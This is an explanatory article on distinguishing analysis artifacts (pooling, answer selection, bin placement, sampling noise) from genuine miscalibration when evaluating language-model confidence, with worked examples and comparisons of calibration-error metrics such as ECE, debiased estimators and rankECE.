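# Telling aggregation artifacts apart from genuine miscalibration in AI evaluation

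## What a calibration curve claims and when it misleads

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. If a weather service is calibrated, rain falls on 60% of the days for which it forecast a 60% chance of rain. AI researchers took the idea from the study of forecasting and apply it to language models, which can attach a probability to each answer. Someone who knows that a model is right nine times in ten when it gives 90% can decide which answers to act on and which to check first.

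To test calibration, evaluators collect many answers, group them by confidence and plot how often the model was right in each group. The plot depends on the model, but also on which answers the evaluators kept, which models they pooled and how wide they made the groups. These choices can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, or a badly calibrated one look well calibrated.

### Confidence, outcomes and the gap

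A model's confidence, p, is the probability it gives that its answer is right or that an event will happen. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the answer is right or the event happens, and 0 otherwise.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses four-option questions, asks the model for a whole number from 0 to 100 and tells it that 25 means a random guess. Evaluators can also read off the probability that the model assigns to its answer while generating text (the token probability), or ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

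Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define perfect calibration by one condition. For every value p that the forecaster uses,

E[Y | P = p] = p.

The left side is the average outcome among all cases with confidence p, or the accuracy at that confidence. Of all answers with confidence 0.8, 80% must be correct, and likewise for every other confidence value in use. The condition applies to averages, not single cases. As Gopalan and Hu point out, two calibrated weather services can give 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, because each service groups that day with a different set of days.

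The gap is mean confidence minus accuracy in a set of answers, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026). *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023), a survey that is otherwise useful for the standard formulas, reverses these directions.

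Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.6 and five with confidence 0.9:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| All ten | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | +0.05 |

Over all ten answers the mean confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy 0.70, so the overall gap is only 0.05. That small number hides two large ones of opposite sign. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancellation by taking absolute values. Evaluators divide the answers into confidence bins, find the absolute gap in each bin, and average these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

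ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

Here that gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. ECE is never smaller than the absolute overall gap, and it equals that gap when every bin errs in the same direction.

An overall gap of zero is therefore weak evidence of calibration. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats the match between forecasts and outcomes over a whole sequence as a minimal "sanity check". Failing it means the forecaster is doing something wrong, but a forecaster who passes may still be making serious mistakes. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call the same condition global balance, which is necessary for calibration but not sufficient.

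Ten answers are far too few to judge a model. With five answers, accuracy can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have shown a gap at 0.9. The noise floor is the expected calibration error of a perfectly calibrated model on a finite sample, and it biases ECE upwards.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six question sets. They grouped the answers by confidence into ten equal bins, plus an eleventh for confidence of exactly 1. The models gave 88% confidence on average and were right on 79% of questions, a gap of 9 percentage points.

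Calibration is different from accuracy. In LifeEval, one of the six sets, models guess the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age, and give the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Even the best possible guesses would score only 56.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% with a mean confidence of 53.4% and an ECE of 0.025. Claude Haiku 3 scored almost the same, 53.0%, but its mean confidence was 79.8% and its ECE was 0.267.

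A calibrated forecaster can also be uninformative. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado take an event that happens 90% of the time in half of all cases and 10% of the time in the other half. A forecaster who always gives 0.5 is calibrated, and so is one who gives 0.9 and 0.1 in the right cases. A calibration curve can't show which is more useful. The Brier score can, because it improves with both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The constant forecaster scores 0.25 and the informed one 0.09. Real models can also do well on one measure and less well on the other. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a strong Brier score but about twice the calibration error of Claude Opus 4.6.

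### Naming the forecaster, the event and the population

A model is calibrated if E[Y | P = p] = p. Whether this holds can depend on how p is obtained, which event Y is being predicted, and which population the average is taken over, so a claim that a model is overconfident is incomplete without all three.

A claim about calibration applies to a model together with the prompt and the method of reading its confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares two kinds of confidence on the same answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. The confidence that models put into words was on average 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities. A calibrated forecaster's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so for each model at most one of the two measures can be calibrated on those questions. The wording of the prompt has a smaller effect. *An Analysis of Training-Free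 Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held the answers fixed and asked for confidence through equivalent prompts. The stated confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and for between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers it crossed a threshold of 0.8.

The event needs a name because people use "miscalibrated" for several different failures. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish four, each with its own target:

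- a model's samples may not match a distribution that the prompt specifies;
- its confidence may not match the correctness of its claims;
- its outputs may not cover the range of valid responses;
- its estimate of its own competence may not match its success.

A model can be well calibrated for one target and poorly calibrated for another. If the prompt specifies a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model can correctly state 70% when asked, yet produce heads at a different rate when simulating the flips. Even when the target is correctness, the event that the confidence refers to can differ between question sets. Michael and colleagues asked for confidence in the model's own answer for most of their question sets, but for HaluEval, a set of prepared true and false answers, they asked for confidence in the prepared answer.

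The population has the largest effect of the three in their data. On the hardest LifeEval questions, where the guess had to fall within one year, models gave 34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%, so they were overconfident by 24.6 points. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, the same models gave 80.5% against 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. The two sets of questions differed mainly in the allowed margin. Models were also underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, and overconfident on logic puzzles. The headline figure of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a mix with more easy ones would shrink or reverse it.

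With these three ingredients, we can define the two explanations for a bent curve. A gap is an artifact if a step of the analysis produced it and the forecaster is calibrated on the population named in the claim. A gap is genuine miscalibration if it exists for the forecaster and population named in the claim, regardless of the analysis.

Whether a calibration gap is genuine or an artifact depends on the evaluator's claim as well as the data. In an example from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), an event happens to every member of one half of a population and to no member of the other half, and a forecaster gives 1/2 for everybody. This forecaster is calibrated on the whole population. Suppose an evaluator collects data only from the half where the event always happens, and finds a gap of −0.5. The gap is an artifact if the evaluator reports that the forecaster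 is underconfident on the whole population, but genuine if the report is about that half alone. Gopalan and Hu describe a less extreme case, in which a disease predictor is calibrated over all patients but miscalibrated for a small group with a certain medical history. A doctor treating that group has good reason to distrust the predictor, even though the hospital's overall figures are correct.

### Pooling keeps calibrated sources on the diagonal

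Researchers often pool confidence-outcome pairs from several models or question sets into one dataset, leaving each confidence unchanged. If every source is calibrated, pooling cannot create an artifact, even when the sources differ greatly in accuracy, typical confidence and size.

The proof takes one line. Among all pooled answers with confidence p, let w₁ be the share that comes from source 1, w₂ the share from source 2, and so on, so that the shares add up to 1. The accuracy of the pooled answers at p is the weighted average of the sources' accuracies at p. Each source is calibrated, so each of these accuracies equals p:

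pooled accuracy at p = w₁p + w₂p + … = (w₁ + w₂ + …)p = p.

Say model A gives confidence 0.8 to 100 answers and gets 80 right, while model B gives 0.8 to 900 answers and gets 720 right. Together they get 800 out of 1,000 right, which is still 0.8. At confidence 0.6, nearly all the answers may come from A instead, and the pooled accuracy will still match the confidence, because the shares cancel at each value of p separately. The proof also doesn't require the sources to be independent. If eleven models answer the same questions and make the same mistakes, the pooled curve becomes noisier but doesn't shift in either direction on average.

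So if a pooled curve departs from the diagonal at some p by more than chance allows, pooling alone cannot be the cause. At least one source is miscalibrated at that p on the questions in the data.

A pooled calibration curve can lie on the diagonal even when its sources are miscalibrated, because one group's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the pooled curve lies close to the diagonal, although one group of decisions is underconfident by 0.05 and another is overconfident by 0.22.

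Averaging replaces several forecasts of the same question with their mean, which changes the confidence itself. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that a combination of calibrated forecasts is in general not calibrated.

### Selection multiplies the odds

Evaluators rarely analyse every answer a model gives. They drop answers they cannot parse, remove questions that look too easy, or keep only questions whose correct answers they know. Whether this filtering distorts the calibration curve at a given confidence level depends on the ratio of the share of correct answers kept to the share of incorrect answers kept.

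Consider all answers with confidence p from a calibrated model. Let a be the probability that a right answer stays in the data and b the probability that a wrong one does. A fraction p of the answers are right, so right answers that stay make up p × a of the original total, and wrong answers that stay make up (1 − p) × b. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of being right after selection:

odds after selection = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (a ÷ b) = odds(p) × r.

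If a right answer stays in the data with probability a, and a wrong answer of the same confidence stays with probability b, the retention ratio is r = a ÷ b. When a fraction p of the answers at that confidence were right before any were removed, the expected accuracy among the remaining answers is pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p).

Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.8, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. An evaluator keeps 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which leaves 160 right and 120 wrong. The retention ratio is 1/3, so the odds of a right answer fall from 4 to 4/3, and accuracy falls from 80% to 160 ÷ 280, or 57%. The unchanged model now looks overconfident by 23 points.

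Accuracy after selection depends only on the ratio between the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers kept. Keeping 2% of the right answers and 6% of the wrong ones would give the same 57% from a much smaller sample. The next table gives this accuracy for a perfectly calibrated model.

| Confidence | r = 1/3 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
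| 0.6 | 33% | 43% | 60% | 75% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

If r is the same at every confidence, the curve is smooth and meets the diagonal at 0 and 1. The gap between them is widest at p = 1 ÷ (1 + √r). For r = 1/3, this is at a confidence of 0.63, where accuracy is 0.37. A moderate selection effect can thus produce a gap three times the 9 points that Michael and colleagues measured.

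The formula has long been used in machine learning, where engineers who want to detect rare events such as fraud often discard most of the ordinary cases before training. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, give the case in which engineers keep all the rare examples and a share β of the common ones, which corresponds to r = 1/β. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, write the relation in log odds, where selection adds a constant. A model trained on undersampled data is calibrated on those data but wrong about the full population. Evaluators have the reverse problem when they undersample the test data, because a model that is right about the full population then looks wrong.

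Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, demonstrated the evaluator's version by simulation. They generated 10,000 cases from a known formula and used the same formula as the model, so the model was perfectly calibrated. When they kept every case without the outcome and half of those with it (r = 1/2), the model appeared to overestimate risk on the calibration plot. When they reversed the proportions (r = 2), it appeared to underestimate risk. Weighting each remaining case by the inverse of its probability of being kept recovered the true curve. In the example above, the same method counts each of the 160 right answers five times and each of the 120 wrong ones 1.67 times, which restores the original 800 and 200. The method requires knowing the probabilities, which are known in a simulation.

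Selection does not shift the calibration curve when right and wrong answers with the same confidence p are equally likely to be kept (r = 1). This is the case whenever selection depends only on the model's confidence. An evaluator could discard every answer below 0.7, or nine in ten of the answers at 0.95, without shifting the remaining points, though points based on fewer answers would be noisier.

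Selecting answers by features of the question, such as topic or length, can distort the calibration curve. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, separates selection that depends on the inputs from selection that depends on the outcome. If selection is independent of the outcome once the inputs are known, it does not change the relation between inputs and outcomes. Consistent with this, Corbin and colleagues found that selecting by features did not change the calibration plot. But their model used those features perfectly, and a language model's confidence will usually miss something. For the forecaster who gives 1/2 for everybody, keeping only one half of the population is selection by a feature, made without looking at the outcomes, but it keeps every case where the event happens and none where it does not, so r is infinite. Selection is safe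 if it is independent of the outcome among answers of equal confidence.

Ordinary data cleaning can break that condition. Michael and colleagues dropped responses they could not parse, a few that gave zero confidence to every option, and 54 in which the model hedged with phrases such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions for which every model had given a usable answer. They did this to compare the models fairly, but it cut their logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If the dropped questions were harder than the models' confidence reflected, wrong answers were removed more often than right answers of equal confidence. In that case r was above 1, and the overconfidence measured on the remaining puzzles understates the overconfidence on the full set. The remaining answers alone cannot show whether this happened, because r depends on the removed ones.

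### From a model's output to a published curve

Up to five steps lie between the two, not always in this order:

1. Combine. Researchers pool answers from several models or question sets, or average several forecasts of one question.
2. Select. They decide which questions and answers enter the analysis.
3. Group. They split the answers, for instance by topic, difficulty or model, and draw a curve for each part.
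4. Bin. They gather answers of similar confidence into one point, and may leave out thin bins; the curves in *CALIBER* (2026) omit any bin with fewer than 10 samples.
5. Summarise. They reduce the curve to a single number such as ECE or the overall gap.

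## Binning and sampling noise

To draw a calibration curve, evaluators must decide how wide to make the confidence bins, where to put their edges and where on the horizontal axis to plot each bin.

With unlimited data, only the plotting position can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Bin edges and widths can hide miscalibration but can't create it. With limited data, every bin falls a little off the diagonal by chance, and ECE counts these errors as miscalibration.

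### Midpoints bend the curve

Suppose a calibrated model assigns a confidence of 0.99 to each of 1,000 answers and gets 990 of them right. The answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. If the evaluator plots this bin at its midpoint, 0.95, the point shows 99% accuracy at 95% confidence, and the model looks underconfident by 4 percentage points. If the evaluator plots it at the mean confidence of its answers, 0.99, the point lies on the diagonal. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes both ways of plotting.

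The false gap equals the distance between the bin's midpoint and its mean confidence, so it is largest where answers cluster near one edge of a bin. Forecasts often cluster near both ends of the scale. A calibrated forecaster may give 1% to many unlikely events, which a midpoint plot puts at 5%, so the forecaster appears to overestimate their probability by 4 points. The curve then runs below the diagonal at the low end and above it at the high end, as it would for an overly cautious forecaster.

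Plotting each bin at its mean confidence removes the effect entirely. If each answer's chance of being right equals its confidence, the bin's expected accuracy equals its mean confidence, so its expected position is on the diagonal.

### Edges matter when confidence is round

Language models often state their confidence in round numbers, so many answers can sit exactly on a bin edge. Researchers do not agree on which bin these answers belong to. With ten equal bins, the definition in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) puts an answer at 0.8 in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. The definition used in a theorem in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) puts it in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. If an evaluator plots each bin at its midpoint, calibrated answers at 0.8 look underconfident by 5 points under the first definition and overconfident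 by 5 points under the second.

Plotting mean confidence prevents this for a calibrated model, but the bin edges still determine which errors of a miscalibrated model cancel. For example, a model might give 100 answers at 0.80 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.85, of which 95 are right. If both groups fall in one bin, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.825, and ECE is 0. If the edge at 0.8 separates them, each group is off by 0.10, and ECE is 0.10.

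Even without bins, a minute change in a forecaster's probabilities can change its ECE drastically, as Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) point out in *Smooth ECE*. The calibrated forecaster from the first section who gives 1/2 to everybody has an ECE of 0. If this forecaster instead gives 0.499 to the half of the population where the event always happens and 0.501 to the half where it never does, ECE rises to 0.501. A binned ECE with an edge at 0.5 also rises to 0.501, while one with a bin from 0.45 to 0.55 stays at 0.

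When a forecaster uses only a few values, evaluators can avoid the problem by giving each value its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend this for the Finnish Meteorological Institute's rain forecasts, which come only in multiples of 10%. Michael and colleagues did this for one value, giving confidence of exactly 1 a separate bin.

### Wide bins hide miscalibration

Merging bins can lower the ECE of the whole population but never raise it. Suppose two confidence values make up shares w₁ and w₂ of all answers and have gaps g₁ and g₂. In separate bins they contribute w₁|g₁| + w₂|g₂| to ECE. In the same bin they contribute |w₁g₁ + w₂g₂|, which is smaller whenever the gaps have opposite signs. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result. The ten answers in the first section's example have an ECE of 0.25 in two bins and 0.05 in one.

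Binning can hide almost any amount of miscalibration. For any choice of bins, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the binned error is 0 but the true calibration error is at least 0.49. Within each bin, the model is far too confident half the time and not nearly confident enough the other half, so the errors cancel.

They also looked for hidden calibration error in real models. They took an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, adjusted its confidences to improve calibration, and measured the remaining error on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Because narrower bins are also noisier, such an increase is good evidence of hidden miscalibration only if the sample is large or the estimate has been corrected for noise.

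No method can measure calibration error accurately for every possible model. If a model never gives exactly the same confidence twice, its answers near 0.5 might each have an even chance of being right, or the exact digits of the confidence might determine which are right. Both cases can produce the same kind of data, although the model is calibrated in the first case and badly miscalibrated in the second. Chatterjee and Barber state formally that, for a model whose confidences cover a range around 0.5, any estimator of the squared calibration error can be off by 0.125 on average, no matter how large the sample. Every estimate therefore relies on an assumption, usually that accuracy changes gradually with confidence or never falls as confidence rises.

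### Why a calibrated model scores above zero

In a finite sample, a calibrated model's points scatter above and below the diagonal. The gaps average to zero over repeated samples, but ECE uses their absolute values, so they add up instead of canceling.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. They study the integrated calibration index, a medical counterpart of ECE that averages the absolute distance between a smooth calibration curve and the diagonal. Suppose the true gap at some confidence is e, and the estimated gap is normally distributed around e with standard error σ. The expected absolute value of the estimate is then the mean of a folded normal distribution:

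μ(e, σ) = σ√(2/π) × exp(−e² ÷ 2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In their example, the true error at one point of the curve is 0.010, but the expected absolute estimate is 0.025. A standard error of 0.03 reproduces this result. The first term contributes about 0.023 and the second about 0.003. At another point, the true error is 0.045 and the expected estimate is 0.047, so the bias is only 0.002. Folding matters most when the true error is small compared with the estimate's standard error, so it affects well-calibrated models more than badly calibrated ones.

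### The noise floor

For a perfectly calibrated model, e is 0 and the formula reduces to σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The accuracy of n answers with confidence p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The noise floor of a bin with n answers is therefore about

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ πn).

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with confidences close to 0.8, and the evaluator divides them into 10 bins of 100, the accuracy in each bin has a standard error of 0.04 and the expected ECE is 0.032. With 50 bins of 20, the standard error is 0.089 and the expected ECE is 0.071. The model would thus appear to be off by about 3 or 7 percentage points, depending on how many bins the evaluator chose. The next table gives the noise floor for other sample sizes.

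| Answers near 0.8 | 10 equal bins | 15 equal bins | 50 equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.071 |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

The floor grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. It is highest for confidences near 0.5 and much lower near 0 and 1. The normal approximation is too rough for the ten-answer example in the first section. An exact calculation for that example gives an expected ECE of 0.14 for a perfectly calibrated model, so more than half of the measured 0.25 could easily be noise.

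More data doesn't reduce the sampling noise in each bin if evaluators use it all to make narrower bins. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the number of answers per bin stays bounded, a calibrated model's expected error stays above a fixed positive number, however large the sample. With 20 answers per bin at a confidence near 0.8, that minimum is 0.071, whether the sample has a thousand answers or a million.

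The noise floor can also penalise a model for being informative. *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) compares a forecaster who gives the true probability of each event with one who always gives 0.5. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both forecasters are calibrated. With a sample of 1,000 events, the expected ECE is about 0.013 for the uninformative forecaster, whose predictions all fall in one bin, and about 0.044 for the informative one, whose predictions are spread across all 20 bins.

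Small groups look worse for the same reason. If a calibrated model answers 2,000 questions on one topic and 100 on another, all with confidences near 0.8, ten equal bins give an expected ECE of 0.02 for the first topic and 0.10 for the second. Michael and colleagues kept 86 logic puzzles, which would give a noise floor of about 0.11 if a model's confidences were spread evenly over ten bins. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that this effect can make a medical model look less well calibrated for under-represented patients than for others. It can also hide real problems in those groups, because the raw numbers mix differences in calibration with differences in sample size.

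They demonstrate the effect with data from GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients. They fitted a model that predicts death within 30 days and tested it on random samples of different sizes. With 500 patients, the calibration index was 0.0130, barely above the noise floor of 0.0120. With 32,000 patients, it fell to 0.0044, although the model had not changed. A second model, fitted on only 500 patients, was genuinely miscalibrated, and its index fell much less, from 0.0194 to 0.0159.

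Wide bins make ECE too low and narrow bins make it too high. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated classifiers with known calibration errors and found that the usual binned estimate can err in either direction. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, but it also depended on the distribution of confidences and on the true calibration curve, which evaluators don't know. Even with the best method they tested, they needed more than 10,000 samples to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only errors above 10%.

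### Subtracting the expected bias

Evaluators can correct for the folding bias because its size follows from a formula. Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose two corrections that need only an estimated gap and its standard error at each point, such as an observed gap of 0.025 with a standard error of 0.03.

- The plug-in method treats the observed gap as the true one. A true gap of 0.025 would produce an average estimate of 0.032, so the bias is about 0.007 and the corrected gap is 0.018.
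- The inversion method finds the true gap that would produce an average estimate of 0.025. This is about 0.009. If the observed gap is below the noise floor of 0.024, no true gap fits, and the method sets it to 0.

The plug-in method corrects too little here because the formula gives a smaller bias for larger gaps, and the observed gap is already inflated. Both methods can be applied locally, to each point of the curve, or globally. Global plug-in subtracts the average bias from the average error. Global inversion multiplies all the observed gaps by a single factor between 0 and 1, chosen so that folding the reduced gaps reproduces the observed average.

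Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested the corrections in simulations with 250 to 4,000 cases per sample. These are their results for one common way of smoothing the curve:

| Method | Average estimate for calibrated models (truth: 0) | Average size of bias for miscalibrated models | Average error for miscalibrated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0245 | 0.0087 | 0.0127 |
| Local plug-in | 0.0180 | 0.0044 | 0.0112 |
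| Global plug-in | 0.0139 | 0.0026 | 0.0112 |
| Local inversion | 0.0149 | 0.0030 | 0.0110 |
| Global inversion | 0.0083 | 0.0024 | 0.0124 |

Global inversion removed two thirds of the false error for calibrated models. No method removed all of it, because none allows a negative corrected error, so chance can only push the estimate upwards. For miscalibrated models, global inversion was hardly more accurate than no correction, even though it had the smallest bias. It sometimes overcorrected, and its estimates still varied from sample to sample.

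The heart attack data show the same pattern. With 500 patients, global inversion lowered the estimate for the well-calibrated model from 0.0130 to 0.0067, still well above the 0.0039 that the method gives with 32,000 patients. For the miscalibrated model, the estimate fell from 0.0194 to 0.0144, slightly below the large-sample value of 0.0158. So the correction is most useful when an evaluator suspects that an apparent error is mostly noise.

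### Other measures of calibration error

Researchers have proposed many replacements for ECE with equal-width bins, each of which solves some of its problems:

| Method | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-mass bins | Bins with very few answers | Some bins become wide; the number of bins still matters |
| Debiased estimator | Upward bias from noise | Measures squared error; misses errors that cancel within a bin |
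| ECE-sweep | Choice of the number of bins | Assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises |
| Isotonic curve | Choice of the number and position of bins | Makes the same assumption; still has a noise floor |
| Kernel-smoothed ECE | Sudden jumps at bin edges | Blurs fine detail; harder to interpret |
| Cumulative plot | Choice of bins or smoothing width | Its scores are not average gaps; opposite errors can cancel |
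| rankECE | Choice of bins and upward bias | Very noisy; measures squared error |

Equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of answers, gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins for every binned measure in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues. The simulated models imitated image classifiers, whose confidences are mostly near 1, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and very few in some of the others. But Roelofs and colleagues measured root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. For ordinary ECE, equal-mass bins can raise the noise floor. For 1,000 answers with confidence near 0.8, the floor is 0.032 with ten bins of 100, but about 0.019 with one bin of 910 and nine bins of 10.

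The number of bins still matters when bins have equal mass. Lu and colleagues ranked a set of image classifiers by ECE with equal-mass bins. The more accurate models had lower calibration errors with 2,000 bins but higher ones with 20.

Lu and colleagues recommend a different score, which squares the gap in each bin and weights it by the square of the bin's share of answers. For a calibrated model, its expected value is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of answers, regardless of the number of bins. The score also favours the more informative of two calibrated models, and in their tests it ranked models more consistently. However, it is not an average gap, and a steady miscalibration adds less to it as the number of bins grows. For questions with several options, their guarantee holds only when the probability of every option is scored, but most studies of language models measure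 only the confidence in the chosen answer.

The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, subtracts the expected noise from each squared gap. For a bin with n answers, mean confidence s and accuracy y, it uses

(s − y)² − y(1 − y) ÷ (n − 1).

If a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 100 answers and gets 84 right, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.00136. Subtracting leaves 0.00024, which corresponds to a gap of 1.5 points instead of 4. Squared errors are easier to correct than absolute ones because noise adds its variance to them whatever the true gap is. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a given accuracy, the number of samples the corrected estimate requires grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the uncorrected estimate requires grows with the number of bins. With 100 bins, the corrected estimate could require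 around a tenth of the data, ignoring constants. Individual corrected estimates can be negative, and averaging many of them makes sense only if evaluators keep the negative ones.

ECE-sweep, proposed by Roelofs and colleagues, uses the data to choose the number of equal-mass bins. It starts with two bins and adds more until a bin has lower accuracy than the one before it, then goes back to the previous number of bins. In simulations of realistic classifiers, its bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator.

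Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether the choice of measure affects decisions. For each of ten image classifiers, they used ECE-sweep and ordinary ECE to choose between three recalibration methods, which adjust a model's confidences after training. ECE-sweep picked the right method for seven classifiers, and ordinary ECE did so for three of those seven. They identified the right method using curves fitted to the same classifiers, so the test depends on how well those curves fit. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator had less bias than ECE-sweep, so it is better for checking whether an apparent error is only noise.

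Isotonic regression determines both the number of bins and their edges. It starts with a separate bin for each confidence value and merges neighbouring bins wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises. If equal numbers of answers at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 69%, the last two merge into one bin at 72%. This avoids the instability that Dimitriadis and colleagues demonstrate with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. For one forecasting method, plots with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins looked drastically different, while isotonic regression gives only one curve.

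Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal that shows how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper on the method, also shows bands around the curve itself, where the true curve may lie. To summarize miscalibration in a single number, Dimitriadis and colleagues measure how much the Brier score improves when the curve's accuracies replace the original confidences. This number can't be negative, because the original confidences are among the options the method chooses from, so a calibrated model will usually score above zero. Halving the curve's error takes about eight times as many answers when confidences are continuous, compared with four times when a forecaster uses a few fixed values.

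Kernel smoothing replaces bins with weights that fall off gradually, so an estimate of the gap at 0.8 counts answers near 0.8 heavily and distant ones hardly at all. The result depends on the kernel's width, which sets how quickly the weights fall. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the width at which the smoothed ECE equals the width itself, and prove that there is exactly one. They then relate this score to the forecaster's distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the forecaster calibrated. The score is at least half this distance and at most twice its square root. The forecaster who gives 0.499 and 0.501 is only 0.001 away from calibration, so its smoothed score can be at most 0.063, compared with an ECE of 0.501.

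These bounds are wide enough that a smoothed score of 0.10 is compatible with any distance between 0.0025 and 0.20. A fixed kernel width makes scores easier to compare with ordinary ECE, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, uses a width of 0.05 for this reason. With this width, the guarantees are slightly weaker, and even a score of zero allows a distance of up to 0.05. Smoothing doesn't guarantee a good estimate. An older kernel method that Roelofs and colleagues tested had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones.

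Cumulative plots need neither bins nor a kernel. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) recommends them especially when data are scarce. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and plots a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the number of answers. The line is roughly flat where the model is calibrated, rises where it is underconfident and falls where it is overconfident. If the horizontal axis counts answers, the slope shows the size of the gap between accuracy and confidence. If the axis shows confidence instead, the line is also steeper where answers are more common, and readers can easily mistake this for a larger gap.

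The largest distance of the line from zero and the range between its highest and lowest points both serve as scores. For 1,000 calibrated answers near 0.8, the theory that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use gives expected values of about 0.016 and 0.020, and both shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Evaluators can't change the scores by choosing different bins, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that this lack of arbitrary settings is an advantage for checking compliance with regulations. But both scores can be smaller than the average gap. In the ten-answer example, the line is at 0.10 after the answers with confidence 0.6 and at −0.05 after those with 0.9, so the range is 0.15, while ECE is 0.25. If overconfidence and underconfidence alternate many times along the scale, the line stays near zero and both scores stay small.

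Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE also sorts the answers by confidence. For each pair of neighbours, it multiplies the two differences between outcome and confidence, then adds up the products and divides by the number of answers. Suppose the model is calibrated and two neighbouring answers both have a confidence of about 0.8. The product is 0.04 if both are right, −0.16 if only one is, and 0.64 if both are wrong. The probabilities are 64%, 32% and 4%, so the average product is exactly 0. rankECE never takes an absolute value or squares a single noisy gap, so there is no folding. If the model is overconfident or underconfident near 0.8, both differences tend to have the same sign and the average product is positive.

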